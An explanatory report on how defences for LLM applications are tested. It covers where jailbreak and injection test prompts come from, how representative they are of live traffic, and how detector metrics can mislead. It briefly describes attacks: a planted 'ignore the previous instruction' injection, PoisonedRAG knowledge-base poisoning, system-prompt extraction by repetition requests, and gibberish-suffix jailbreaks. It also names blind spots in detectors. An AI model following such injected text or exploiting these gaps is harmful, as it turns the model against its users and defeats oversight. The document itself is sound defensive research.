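# Where the prompts used to test AI defences come from, and whether they represent real deployments

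## What does a defence test measure, and why does the source of its prompts matter?

A large language model (LLM) application is a product built around a text-generating model, such as a customer-service chatbot, a coding assistant, or an agent that reads someone's email and acts on it. Security teams worry that a user may get the model to help with something harmful, or that an outsider may take control of the model and turn it against the user. A defence is anything meant to stop either of these. Developers judge a defence by running test prompts against it and counting how many attacks it lets through and how many harmless inputs it blocks by mistake.

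Testers often take prompts from public benchmarks or hacking competitions, buy them from security companies, or have another language model write them, rather than collecting them from the live system that the defence will protect. A test score therefore depends on the prompts as well as the defence. Whether the defence would perform similarly on a live system depends on how the test prompts compare with what users and attackers send there.

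### Defences and the attacks they face

One defence is to train the model itself to decline harmful requests, after it has learned from large amounts of internet text. This is called refusal training or safety training. Other defences are filters that work outside the model. An input filter checks the prompt before the model processes it, an output filter checks the answer, and either can end the exchange. A prompt-injection detector is an input filter that only labels text as an attack or as harmless. Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) say in *PromptShield* that detectors are appealing because a developer can add one to an existing model without retraining anything.

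A live product can combine several of these defences, and a test score does not always show which one produced the result. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a safety benchmark for language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored a perfect 1.00, entirely because moderation filters blocked the prompts before they reached either model. The scores show that the filters worked on these prompts, but not how the two models would have responded.

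The simplest attack is an undisguised harmful request. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model give help it would normally refuse, for instance by asking the model to play a character with no rules or by encoding the request in a cipher. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies jailbreaks as one kind of direct attack, meaning an attack by the person using the system.

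Prompt injection exploits a weakness in the design of language models, which receive instructions and data through the same channel. The developer writes a system prompt, which contains the standing instructions for one application, and the application then adds the text to process. Jacob and colleagues give the example of a bot instructed to summarise a passage. The passage is the US Declaration of Independence, but someone has added a line near the end telling the model to ignore the previous instruction and output the word "Injected", which a vulnerable model does.

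In a direct injection, the user types the overriding instruction. In an indirect injection, the instruction arrives in an email, a web page or a tool output (the text a search tool or database returns to an AI agent), and the user is often the victim. A small amount of planted text can be enough. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models, describes an attack called PoisonedRAG that adds five malicious texts per target question to a knowledge base of millions of documents and succeeds about 90% of the time.

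In another attack, system-prompt extraction, someone tries to make the model reveal its standing instructions. NIST reports research in which a small set of fixed queries, such as asking the model to repeat all sentences in the conversation, recovered more than 60% of the prompts for some models and datasets.

A jailbreak doesn't have to involve an application's instructions, and an injection may ask only for something harmless, such as the word "Injected". A test full of jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence about injections, and vice versa. Jacob and colleagues complain that some existing detectors conflate the two.

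There are also few real cases to copy. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks, ranked prompt injection first among LLM risks in August 2026 for the third year running. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it did so despite relatively few recorded incidents.

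### The ingredients of a test

A single test in AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for AI agents, has many parts. *Heads of Security* (2026) describes AgentDojo as pairing legitimate user tasks with injected tasks in tool outputs, across four simulated environments: a workspace, Slack, a bank and a travel service. To run one pair, the tester needs a system prompt for the agent, a legitimate task, realistic surroundings such as an inbox with other emails, the attack text, a place to put the attack, and a rule for deciding whether it worked.

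Each of these can change the result. The software behind *MetaPI* (2026), a method for turning ordinary agent benchmarks into injection tests, files every result under a key computed from the attack's position, objective, wording and encoding, and from the harmless run, the defence, the models, the step limit and the system prompt. If a tester changes any of these, the software treats the run as a new measurement. Published scores should probably be read the same way, as results for one specific setup.

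The system prompt is the easiest part of a test to overlook. *Render Before Reading* (2026), a study of an injection defence, ran Claude Haiku 4.5 with a system prompt telling the agent that it had enough information to act and should not ask for clarification. This was sensible, because an agent that stops to ask questions completes neither the user's task nor the attacker's. But a bank might well instruct its own agent to ask for clarification before acting.

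Many tests leave out the application. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) criticises most safety benchmarks for testing the bare model, and cites work in which small changes to a system prompt, or just to its length, compromised safety.

The prompts themselves come from six main sources:

- Public benchmarks are fixed sets of test cases that researchers publish so that others can rerun the same test.
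- Vendor catalogues are collections of attacks that security companies maintain for their own testing products.
- Competitions yield attacks that people wrote to win a game or a prize, as in HackAPrompt, a crowdsourced contest with ten challenges.
- Synthetic prompts are test prompts that a language model wrote.
- Public conversation logs are real users' chats released for research, such as WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M.
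- Production logs are an operator's private records of what users and tools sent to a live system.

One test can draw on several of these at once. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, for example, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained Anthropic's jailbreak filters on synthetic data, used WildChat to decide how sensitive the filters should be, paid people to attack the system, and measured a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic. That rate describes real users, although it counts all refusals, whether or not they were justified. The evidence about attacks describes what the hired attackers thought of trying, and measuring refusals on real traffic does not make that evidence equally realistic.

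The convenience sample is at the other end. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) tested ten small open models with 94 prompts gathered from Reddit, GitHub, public datasets and research papers. Of these prompts, 71% succeeded against one model, and none succeeded against six others. The six zeros are hard to interpret because nobody can say what population of attacks the 94 prompts represent.

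### The numbers a test reports

The attack success rate is the share of test attacks that achieve their goal. AgentDojo measures it by checking the final state of the simulated environment, for example whether money was transferred. It also reports utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes, because a defence that shut the agent down would reduce the attack success rate to zero.

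"Achieve their goal" can be defined more or less strictly. *Render Before Reading* reports a strict rate, which requires the agent to carry out the attacker's action with the right details, and a relaxed rate, which also counts botched attempts. The success rate also depends on the number of tries. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports the share of cases in which at least one of N attempts succeeds. An attack with a 10% success rate on a single try has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, if the tries are independent.

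*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that an attack success rate makes sense only as an estimate of something, just as a survival rate among trial patients estimates the rate for a wider group of patients. What it estimates depends on which harmful goals the testers sampled and in what proportions, how they configured and attacked the system, and what they counted as success. The paper likens comparing two success rates that differ in these respects to comparing three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) likewise argues that a harm rate is not a property of the model, because changing the attack procedure, the scoring rule or the sampling changes the rate while the model stays the same.

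Detectors need different measures. A detector typically gives each input a score, and the application blocks inputs that score above a threshold chosen by the operator. At a given threshold, the detection rate is the share of attacks that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

Researchers often report the area under the curve (AUC) to avoid committing to a threshold. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The AUC equals the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless input. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

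Most of the curve, however, covers thresholds that no operator would use. Jacob and colleagues ran several detectors on the same data. Meta's PromptGuard had a higher AUC than InjecGuard, 0.874 compared with 0.765. But with thresholds set so that each detector flagged about 1% of harmless inputs, PromptGuard caught 12.8% of the attacks and InjecGuard caught 20.4%. An operator who cannot tolerate more false alarms than that should prefer InjecGuard, despite its lower AUC.

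The threshold also depends on the data used to set it. In a real deployment, the operator has to set it before the traffic arrives. Jacob and colleagues set theirs on the same data they used for the final scores, and write that in retrospect they should have used separate data. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), which re-evaluates detectors for agents, took a similar shortcut and acknowledges that it favours the detectors.

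Detection rate and attack success rate are easy to confuse because both seem to measure how well a defence stops attacks. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) count an attack as successful if the detector labels it harmless, whether or not the model behind the detector would then follow it. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of detectors' confidence when they err, 39% to 44% of the attacks that two production detectors missed went on to work, so more than half of them failed anyway. Of the attacks the detectors caught, 37% to 46% would have worked. The detectors were therefore not noticeably better at catching attacks that would work than attacks that would fail.

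### Why rare attacks change the meaning of an alarm

The base rate is the share of traffic that consists of attacks. It does not affect the detection rate, which is calculated only from attacks, or the false-positive rate, which is calculated only from harmless inputs. But it greatly affects how likely it is that an alarm was triggered by a real attack.

The table shows how a hypothetical detector that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless inputs would perform on a test set that is half attacks, and on a million live requests that contain the same number of attacks.

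| | Half-and-half test set | Live traffic |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 2,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Attacks | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct alarms (95% of attacks) | 950 | 950 |
| False alarms (1% of harmless inputs) | 10 | 9,990 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 99% | 9% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. In the second it has 999,000 chances to be wrong about a harmless request, and 1% of those is a lot of requests. Writing π for the base rate, D for the detection rate and F for the false-positive rate, the share of correct alarms is

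πD / (πD + (1 − π)F).

When attacks are rare, a tenfold fall in the share of interactions that are attacks (π) reduces the share of interventions that are correct about as much as a tenfold rise in the false-positive rate (F). *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a defence that stops 90% of attacks. If 1% of interactions are attacks and the defence wrongly interrupts 1% of harmless ones, 47.6% of its interventions are correct. If only 0.1% are attacks, its false-positive rate has to fall to 0.1% to keep that share about the same, at 47.4%. Whether that is good enough depends on how disruptive an intervention is. Many false alarms may be acceptable if the intervention is a phone call to confirm a large bank transfer, but not if it blocks a routine call.

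Published tests mostly resemble the first column of the table. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of systems that look for signs of hijacking or other anomalies in an agent's activity log. In the test sets that mixed harmless and bad cases, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples, and no evaluation varied that share. The share of attacks can be similarly high in tests of injection detectors. One set in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, taken from the BIPIA benchmark, contains 2,435 injected texts and 1,200 harmless ones, so about two thirds of the texts are attacks.

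Abbasi and colleagues then applied the formula to detectors they had trained themselves. One had an AUC of 0.879, which many papers would present as a respectable result. When 2% of sessions were attacked, 7.6% of its alarms were correct, or about twelve false alarms for every true one. When 0.1% were attacked, 0.4% of its alarms were correct. At the 2% attack rate, the share of correct alarms also varied from 3.9% to 11.7%, depending on how many of the harmless sessions resembled attacks.

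### Deployment traffic is a mixture

Both the harmless and the harmful parts of live traffic are varied. Kaur describes deployment traffic as a mixture of ordinary use, requests that look like misuse, deliberate attacks, and variants of these in other languages, in code or in role-play. A defence's overall failure rate is the average of its failure rates on these components, weighted by each component's share of the traffic.

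Suppose, with invented numbers, that a defence lets harm through in 0.01% of ordinary requests, 2% of misuse requests and 30% of deliberate attacks. If 98.9% of requests are ordinary, 1% are misuse and 0.1% are deliberate attacks, the overall rate is about 0.06%. If deliberate attacks double to 0.2% of traffic, the overall rate rises to about 0.09%, even though the defence has not changed. A tester who used only deliberate attacks would report 30%, which is also correct but measures how often those attacks succeed, not how often harm gets through across all requests.

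The weights also depend on where the defence is deployed. Jacob and colleagues contrast a detector that one application runs on its own requests with one that a model provider runs on everything its customers send. The provider's detector checks a vast amount of ordinary chat, in which injections are very unlikely because users have little reason to attack themselves. False alarms on chat therefore matter far more for that detector than for one in a single email application.

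So a set of prompts can represent one component well and the others badly. Chat logs such as LMSYS-Chat-1M mostly record ordinary use. Kaur points out that a benchmark of attacks could differ greatly from ordinary use and still resemble real attack traffic, as its designers intend. Finding out how much actual benchmarks differ from what users send requires measurement.

### Why a clean test can say nothing about deployment

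Let Q be the distribution of test prompts and P the distribution of deployment prompts. Kaur shows that finding no failures in a sample of prompts from Q does not imply that failures are rare under P.

An email assistant might resist every injection except those hidden in calendar invitations, which it always obeys. If one in 10,000 attacks in the test distribution is hidden in an invitation, a tester who runs 500 attacks has a 95% chance of seeing no failures. Even with 5,000 attacks, a clean result is more likely than not. But if real attackers have discovered this weakness and hide 60% of their attacks in invitations, the assistant will fail against 60% of attacks on the live product, even if it had no failures in testing.

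If invitations were rarer in the test and more common in deployment than in this example, the failure rate under Q could be arbitrarily close to zero while the rate under P approached 100%. The clean result limits the failure rate under Q, and testing more prompts tightens that limit, but it doesn't limit the failure rate under P without a further assumption connecting the two distributions.

One such assumption is that no kind of prompt is more than c times as common in deployment as in the test. The failure rate in deployment is then at most c times the failure rate in the test, because each failing prompt counts for at most c times as much. Kaur calculates that zero failures in 520 independent prompts puts the test failure rate below 0.57% with 95% confidence. If c is 3, the deployment rate is below about 1.7%. For the email assistant, c is at least 6,000, so the limit is far above 100%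 and rules nothing out.

Testers who take their prompts from a benchmark or a catalogue usually don't know c. An operator who samples at random from its own recent logs can assume c is close to 1 as long as its traffic doesn't change, but attackers have good reason to change it.

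## How far are benchmark prompts from what users send?

### How researchers wrote AdvBench and HarmBench

AdvBench, with 520 prompts, and HarmBench, with 400 text prompts, are two of the most widely cited public collections of harmful requests. Researchers built both to study attacks on language models and did not try to sample what people ask chatbots.

AdvBench comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which introduced an automatic way to jailbreak models. The method adds a string of apparent gibberish to a harmful request, then changes the string piece by piece until the model is likely to begin its answer with something like "Sure, here's". To test this, the researchers needed a large supply of requests that models normally refuse. They wrote 50 by hand. Then they repeatedly picked five examples at random, showed them to an uncensored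 version of the open model Vicuna, and asked it for ten more. (The paper gives the total as 500, but Kaur counts 520.)

The paper prints fifteen of these requests, each a command of 8 to 19 words with no background or reason. The list is also repetitive, with one request for a tutorial on committing identity theft and another for step-by-step instructions for stealing someone's identity.

Without the gibberish, GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8% of these blunt requests, and Claude 2 and PaLM-2 complied with none. When the researchers tried several gibberish strings per request and counted any success, GPT-3.5 complied with 86.6%. The requests suited the experiment because the low baseline made the attack's effect easy to see. But a team that sends AdvBench prompts to a model today without an attack is only repeating the baseline test, in which some models already refused every request in 2023.

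*HarmBench* (2024) aimed to make attacks and defences comparable. Earlier papers had used different requests and scoring rules, and even the length at which testers cut off a model's answers could change the attack success rate by up to 30%. For the new set, GPT-4 summarised the usage policies of four AI companies, and several of the researchers wrote requests that would break laws or widely held norms.

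Of HarmBench's 400 text prompts, 200 are stand-alone requests modelled partly on AdvBench, 100 ask for copyrighted text, and 100 come with context. One of the prompts with context gives the profile of a first-time voter who loves animals, and asks for a personal email persuading her that Republicans stuffed ballot boxes. The context makes the model's help more useful to a wrongdoer. One of the researchers spent ten minutes on Google looking for answers to 20 requests from each of several sets. The search found answers for half of the AdvBench sample but for none of the sampled HarmBench requests with context.

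The researchers also removed or rewrote requests that people might well send for good reasons. Their example is asking how to insert custom DNA into a virus, which many biology students and researchers might want to know. This makes scoring simpler, because refusal is nearly always the right response to the requests that remain. But it probably also removes some of the hardest cases for a live product, where a student and an attacker may type the same words.

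### Public test sets in 2026

*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which only 12 were used in evaluations of leading models by March 2024. The paper's own standard test, run by Stanford, includes HarmBench among its five benchmarks.

HarmBench is still in use there, although it no longer separates models well. AIMS's *HarmBench*, a page from another Stanford group, lists results for 81 models and marks the benchmark as saturated. The Stanford test sends each request directly, whereas the original procedure wraps the requests in 16 kinds of attack. A good score on the direct version therefore shows that a model refuses undisguised requests, but gives little information about how it handles jailbreaks. Other public sets have saturated too. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models,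 dropped WildGuardTest from one of its indexes for this reason.

The same company launched a Safety Index on 1 December 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index combines four public evaluations (FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench) with an in-house set that tests whether refusals survive common attack techniques. AdvBench and HarmBench are not among the five. Each model receives harmful requests and harmless ones about the same kinds of harm. Its score is a weighted average of how often it refuses the harmful requests and how often it answers the harmless ones, with more weight on the refusals.

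*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) shows how public prompt sets have changed since AdvBench. Experts wrote its 500 adversarial prompts, each of which has its own scoring rubric and a harmless counterpart. Scale AI, the company behind it, also keeps a further set private so that developers cannot train on it. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* keeps all of its benchmark items private. These steps make a high score harder to get by accident or memorisation, but they don't make the prompts more like user traffic, because experts still write them.

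The Safety Index also resembles HarmBench in what it leaves out. Its first version covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It omits bias and manipulation, where the right answer is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where the right answer depends heavily on context. This is a reasonable start, but a company choosing a model for a human-resources chatbot would probably care most about the omitted areas.

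Running more benchmarks doesn't necessarily help much either. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues analysed eight safety benchmarks across 192 models and warn that such benchmarks duplicate one another and that their scores correlate heavily. The scores could correlate simply because cautious models are cautious everywhere, so finding out whether the prompts are alike requires comparing the prompts themselves.

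### Measuring the distance

In July 2026, Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced this dataset of one million conversations with 25 models. The conversations came from 210,000 IP addresses through two public sites, a Vicuna demo and Chatbot Arena. On Chatbot Arena, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and choose the better answer.

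Kaur measured similarity in two ways. The simpler one, TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), looks at shared words. It turns each prompt into a list of numbers, one for every word in the vocabulary. In the standard version, a word's number is the number of times it occurs in the prompt, multiplied by log(N/n), where N is the number of prompts in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. A word like "the" therefore counts for almost nothing, and a word like "ransomware" counts for a lot. The usual way to compare two prompts with lists a and b is to take the cosine of the angle between them,

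a · b / (|a| |b|),

which is 0 if the prompts have no words in common and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions.

TF-IDF misses paraphrases such as "How do I pick a lock?" and "Ways to open a door without its key", which share almost no words. Kaur's other measure, sentence embeddings, can detect them. It uses a small neural network called all-MiniLM-L6-v2 to convert each prompt into a list of numbers. The network is trained to give similar lists to sentences with similar meanings. The same cosine formula is then used to compare the lists.

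The two measures gave nearly the same results. Benchmark prompts had an average similarity to one another of 0.18 by TF-IDF and 0.19 by embeddings. Their average similarity to the user queries was less than a third as high, at 0.057 and 0.055 respectively.

The benchmarks are clearly not random samples of user queries, because the two averages would then be about equal. But the gap doesn't show whether the benchmark prompts are a narrow slice of real traffic or unlike anything users send. Questions about Python from the same log would presumably also resemble one another more than they resemble the rest of the log, even though users sent all of them. It would help to know how similar user queries are to one another and how close each benchmark prompt is to its nearest user query.

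Kaur also calculated distances between whole sets of prompts. The sliced Wasserstein distance projects both sets onto many lines and measures how far the points of one set would have to move to match the other. Maximum mean discrepancy compares the average similarity within each set with the average similarity between the sets. Both measures confirmed that the benchmarks differ from the user queries. However, AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as the benchmarks were from the user queries (0.014 to 0.020).

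Kaur concludes that AdvBench and HarmBench cover a narrow, partly redundant region, and that using both brings a tester no closer to deployment traffic. The distances support the conclusion about deployment but fit less well with redundancy, since AdvBench is about as far from HarmBench as the benchmarks are from ordinary chat.

Kaur stresses that the comparison covers only ordinary use, so it does not show how far the benchmarks are from real attacks. Measuring that would require a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

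### Real traffic differs from product to product

Even for ordinary use, how closely benchmark prompts match what users send depends on which users were logged. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares LMSYS-Chat-1M with WildChat, a log from a free chatbot whose users agreed to share their conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, where people went largely to test models, so its conversations are shorter and contain more edge cases and badly defined tasks. WildChat users were mostly trying to get something done, and gave longer and more complex instructions. Models refused about 2.5% of the time in LMSYS-Chat-1M and less than 1% in WildChat. Liu and colleagues also found LMSYS-Chat-1M users praising a model's answers to coax it into harmful tasks, so the log Kaur uses to represent ordinary use includes some attempted jailbreaks.

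A change of product can make a larger difference. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected about 24,000 conversations with chatbots that can search the web. The average prompt was 57.1 words long, compared with 594.9 words in a sample of 100,000 WildChat conversations. They attribute the difference to what people wanted, since search users ask more questions about current facts. A few very long prompts probably also raise the WildChat average, because some users paste in whole documents or blocks of code. The longest run to 700,000 characters.

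Search Arena also differs from two standard tests that developers use for search chatbots, SimpleQA and BrowseComp, which are both in English. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions averaging 16.3 words, and BrowseComp consists of deliberately difficult puzzles averaging 103.3 words. In Search Arena, only 19.3% of prompts were simple factual lookups, and 41.7% were not in English. A tester could mix the two sets to match the average length of real prompts and still miss most of what people ask for.

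The same contrast appears among tests of general helpfulness. MT-Bench has 80 questions that people wrote to cover the common types in LMSYS-Chat-1M. WildBench has 1,024 questions that researchers selected from the same source as WildChat, and these are longer and more complex than MT-Bench's. So a test can cover the same topics as real traffic and still be easier, although WildBench is a selection rather than a random sample.

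Many benchmark prompts are about hacking, so it is useful to know how often users ask about security. Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, searched 3.2 million WildChat conversations for prompts about digital security and privacy. They first removed conversations that were flagged as toxic or not in English, then duplicates, prompts of more than 7,000 characters, and prompts that began with known jailbreak phrases. This left 1.7 million prompts. Two language models classified each prompt, and a third decided when they disagreed. This process identified 14,727 prompts about security or privacy, or about 0.9%.

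The researchers checked the models against 500 prompts they had labelled by hand. The models found 86% of the security prompts, and 98% of the prompts the models picked were in fact security prompts. The researchers had used keywords to find enough security prompts for this check, so the models may do worse on prompts that describe a security problem without the usual vocabulary.

Kim and colleagues then read 450 of the prompts, 50 from each of nine subject categories. A third asked for general knowledge, such as what a covert channel is. Others asked how to protect an account or what the chatbot itself could do. Only 31 (6.9%) asked for help with something harmful, such as bypassing a Windows login. Judging by AdvBench's printed examples, nearly all of its requests about computers ask for harmful help.

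But 6.9% is not an estimate of how often people misuse chatbots, because taking 50 prompts from every category gives rare subjects as much weight as common ones, and the filters had removed toxic conversations and many jailbreaks. A team could use these prompts to see how a defence treats people with ordinary security questions, but to study attackers it would need the prompts that Kim and colleagues removed.

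### Does the distance change how a defence behaves?

Kaur compared texts and did not run a defence on them, so the comparison doesn't show whether a defence would treat them differently. A good filter should block a request for bomb-making instructions whether it is a one-line command or comes at the end of a long story, even though the two prompts look very different. Similar prompts can also get different treatment. "How do I kill a Python process?" shares most of its words with a question about killing a person. In the AdvBench experiments, adding gibberish to harmful requests, without changing the requests themselves, turned most of GPT-3.5's refusals into answers.

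The choice of test prompts can change which version of a model looks more helpful. Liu and colleagues trained two versions of a small model, Vicuna-7B, on improved answers to questions where the original answer had disappointed the user. The improved answers took account of the user's complaint in one version but not in the other. Using the complaints raised the score on MT-Bench, whose questions are hand-written, from 6.53 to 6.68. It lowered the score on WildBench, whose questions come from WildChat users, from 28.7 to 24.5, which was worse than the model had scored before any of this training. A developer who tested only on MT-Bench would have chosen the wrong version for users like those in WildChat. The two tests also differ in difficulty and clarity, so it's hard to say which difference caused the reversal.

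An early example for defences is ToxicChat, a dataset that Zi Lin and colleagues released in 2023. At the time, many tools for detecting toxic text were trained on social media posts. The researchers labelled real user prompts from the Vicuna demo and ran existing detectors on them. The detectors did poorly, partly because chatbot users ask for harmful things in polite or roundabout ways that are rare in hostile social media posts.

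## Does a detector that scores well on one set of prompts work on another?

Most tests of prompt-injection and jailbreak detectors are easier than the one in ToxicChat. Researchers pool several public datasets, train the detector on part of each, and test it on the rest. The test prompts are new to the detector but come from the same sources as its training prompts, and AUCs above 0.99 are common. A live application is a new source, so testing on prompts from a source not used in training better predicts how the detector will perform there.

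### Leave-one-dataset-out testing

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much a detector's results depend on the set of prompts used to test it. Fomin, who works at the security vendor Zenity, pooled 18 public datasets containing 105,000 samples, 47% of them malicious. The attacks include the harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and injections hidden in emails and tool outputs. The harmless samples include ordinary instructions and emails from the Enron archive.

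The detector is a simple one called a linear probe. Fomin feeds each text to a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, and records the 4,096 numbers with which the model's last layer represents the end of the user's message. If h is this list of numbers, the detector's score is

1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b))),

where training chooses the weights w and the constant b so that attacks score close to 1 and harmless texts close to 0.

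Ordinary five-fold cross-validation tests the detector as follows:

1. Shuffle all the samples and divide them into five equal parts.
2. Train the detector on four parts and score the fifth.
3. Repeat until every part has had its turn as the test.
4. Calculate the AUC from all the scores.

Every dataset has samples in all five parts, so the detector always trains on the same sources it is tested on. Leave-one-dataset-out testing instead holds out one whole dataset in each round. To score the Enron emails, for example, Fomin trains a detector on all the other datasets. This takes 17 rounds because Fomin merged two password-extraction datasets.

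The AUC was 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 when the detector had not trained on the tested dataset. The chance of a random harmless text scoring above a random attack therefore rose about 22-fold, from 0.4% to 8.8%. Fomin repeated the comparison with probes on three other language models, and across all four the AUC gap ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

The 0.912 may slightly understate how well the detector works, because it pools scores from 17 separately trained detectors whose scores from 0 to 1 may not be comparable. Accuracy on one dataset at a time avoids this problem, and the table shows it for the six datasets that come with an official test set.

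| Dataset | Accuracy when its samples were in the training data | Accuracy when they were not |
|---|---|---|
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav (jailbreaks and injections) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks and role-play) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (harmless emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard (mixed attacks) | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset (injections) | 80.2% | 77.7% |

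The Enron row is the easiest to relate to practice because all of its emails are harmless, so every error is a false alarm. A detector trained on Enron data wrongly flagged 0.8% of these business emails, compared with 17.4% for one that wasn't.

The size of the loss is hard to predict. On datasets left out of training, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a benchmark of injections in tool outputs, but only 42.8% of those in HarmBench. The same kind of probe on a smaller model, Qwen-3.5-2B, caught none of InjecAgent's attacks, although its AUC in cross-validation was 0.998.

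Leave-one-dataset-out scores can still be too high, because the remaining datasets may resemble the missing one. The detector's combined accuracy on AdvBench and HarmBench was 71.1% when Fomin left them out of training one at a time, but 44.6% when Fomin left out both, so training on each had helped the detector with the other.

The language model a detector is built on may also have been trained on the test prompts. Goehausen and Sousa (2026) write in *Gate AI* that well-known injection datasets are almost certainly in the pretraining data of any modern detector built on a public model. Even if AdvBench is left out of a probe's training data, Llama may already have been trained on it.

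Goehausen and Sousa's paper, another example of current practice, evaluates a commercial detector, Gate, on 16 public datasets. Its headline result is an F1 score of 97.4% at a 1% false-positive rate. (F1 combines the share of attacks that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.) That score comes from ordinary cross-validation, so it measures how Gate performs on sources it has trained on. As a check, Goehausen and Sousa also run leave-one-dataset-out tests, and they report that the detector does much worse on one dataset, which has an unusual role-playing structure, than on the rest.

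### Recognising the dataset instead of the attack

Six of Fomin's datasets contain only attacks, and five contain none. A detector could label all 10,000 Enron emails correctly by recognising the dataset, without learning anything about attacks. This shortcut raises cross-validation scores because the test data also contains Enron emails. When Enron is held out, most of the remaining emails come from datasets of email attacks, so the detector may learn to flag emails as attacks. That would explain many of the false alarms on Enron.

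Fomin trained a classifier to guess which of the 18 datasets a sample came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. It used features from a sparse autoencoder, which converts a model's internal numbers into a much longer list, mostly zeros, in which each entry ideally stands for one concept. With the original numbers as input, accuracy was still 89.1%.

Fomin then looked for features that the detector relied on only because of a particular dataset. If w is a feature's weight when the detector trains on everything, and w₋ᵢ is its weight when dataset i is missing, the feature's retention is the smallest value of

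w₋ᵢ / w

over all the datasets. A retention near 1 means that the feature is useful whichever dataset is missing. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5, and found that 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts. The count depends a lot on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.3 the share is 14%, and with 0.7 it is 56%.

Fomin doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap, because deleting all 14 changed the AUC by only 0.1 points. Other features apparently provided the same information. Single-class datasets can't fully explain the gap either. The average gap was still 12.5 points on the five datasets with a more even mixture of attacks and harmless prompts, where recognising the dataset doesn't reveal whether a prompt is an attack.

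Fomin tried seven remedies, most of them standard ways to make a classifier less dependent on where its data came from. They included giving small datasets more weight, balancing the categories of attack, and penalising the detector for using information that reveals the dataset. The remedies changed the leave-one-dataset-out score by between -1.75 and +0.7 points.

Fomin's least successful remedy was to remove the 16 directions in the model's internal numbers that best identify the dataset. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one set of email attacks but fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect, so some of the information that identifies a dataset also helps to identify attacks. This makes sense for InjecAgent, where every attack arrives inside a tool output, because removing information about what a tool output looks like takes away a useful clue.

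### Carrying a threshold to new data

A linear probe is a research tool, and companies are more likely to download a finished detector and choose a threshold. *Confidently Wrong* tests what happens when they use the detector on different data. It sets the threshold of each of three released detectors to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in the Deepset collection, then keeps that threshold for all other data.

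The share of attacks that the detectors missed ranged from 1% to 97%. The larger version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 missed 1% of jailbreaks but 69% of injections that told a model to change its output, for example by answering in code. False alarm rates also varied. ProtectAI's v2 detector flagged 1% of harmless prompts but 40% of harmless emails and tables.

Such a failure can happen because the detector's threshold is wrong for the new prompts, which is easy to fix, or because the detector can't reliably rank attacks above harmless documents, which is harder to fix. *Confidently Wrong* also used a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-7B, to judge whether each text contained an injection. On the output-changing injections, the model had an AUC of 0.909, so it usually ranked attacks above harmless documents. It still missed 80.5% of the attacks, because both kinds of text mostly scored below the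 threshold. An operator could catch many of these attacks by using its own harmless documents to set a new threshold. ProtectAI's detector had an AUC of 0.42 on the same injections, which is worse than guessing, so no threshold would have helped much.

The choice of test set can also change which detector looks best. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, trained a range of detectors on 694 prompts from AdvBench, JailbreakBench and Deepset, then tested them on three sets from other sources. DeBERTa, a neural network, did best on a mixture of HarmBench requests and ordinary instructions, while a simple model based on TF-IDF did worst. The simple model did best on a mixture of injections and harmless prompts full of suspicious words.

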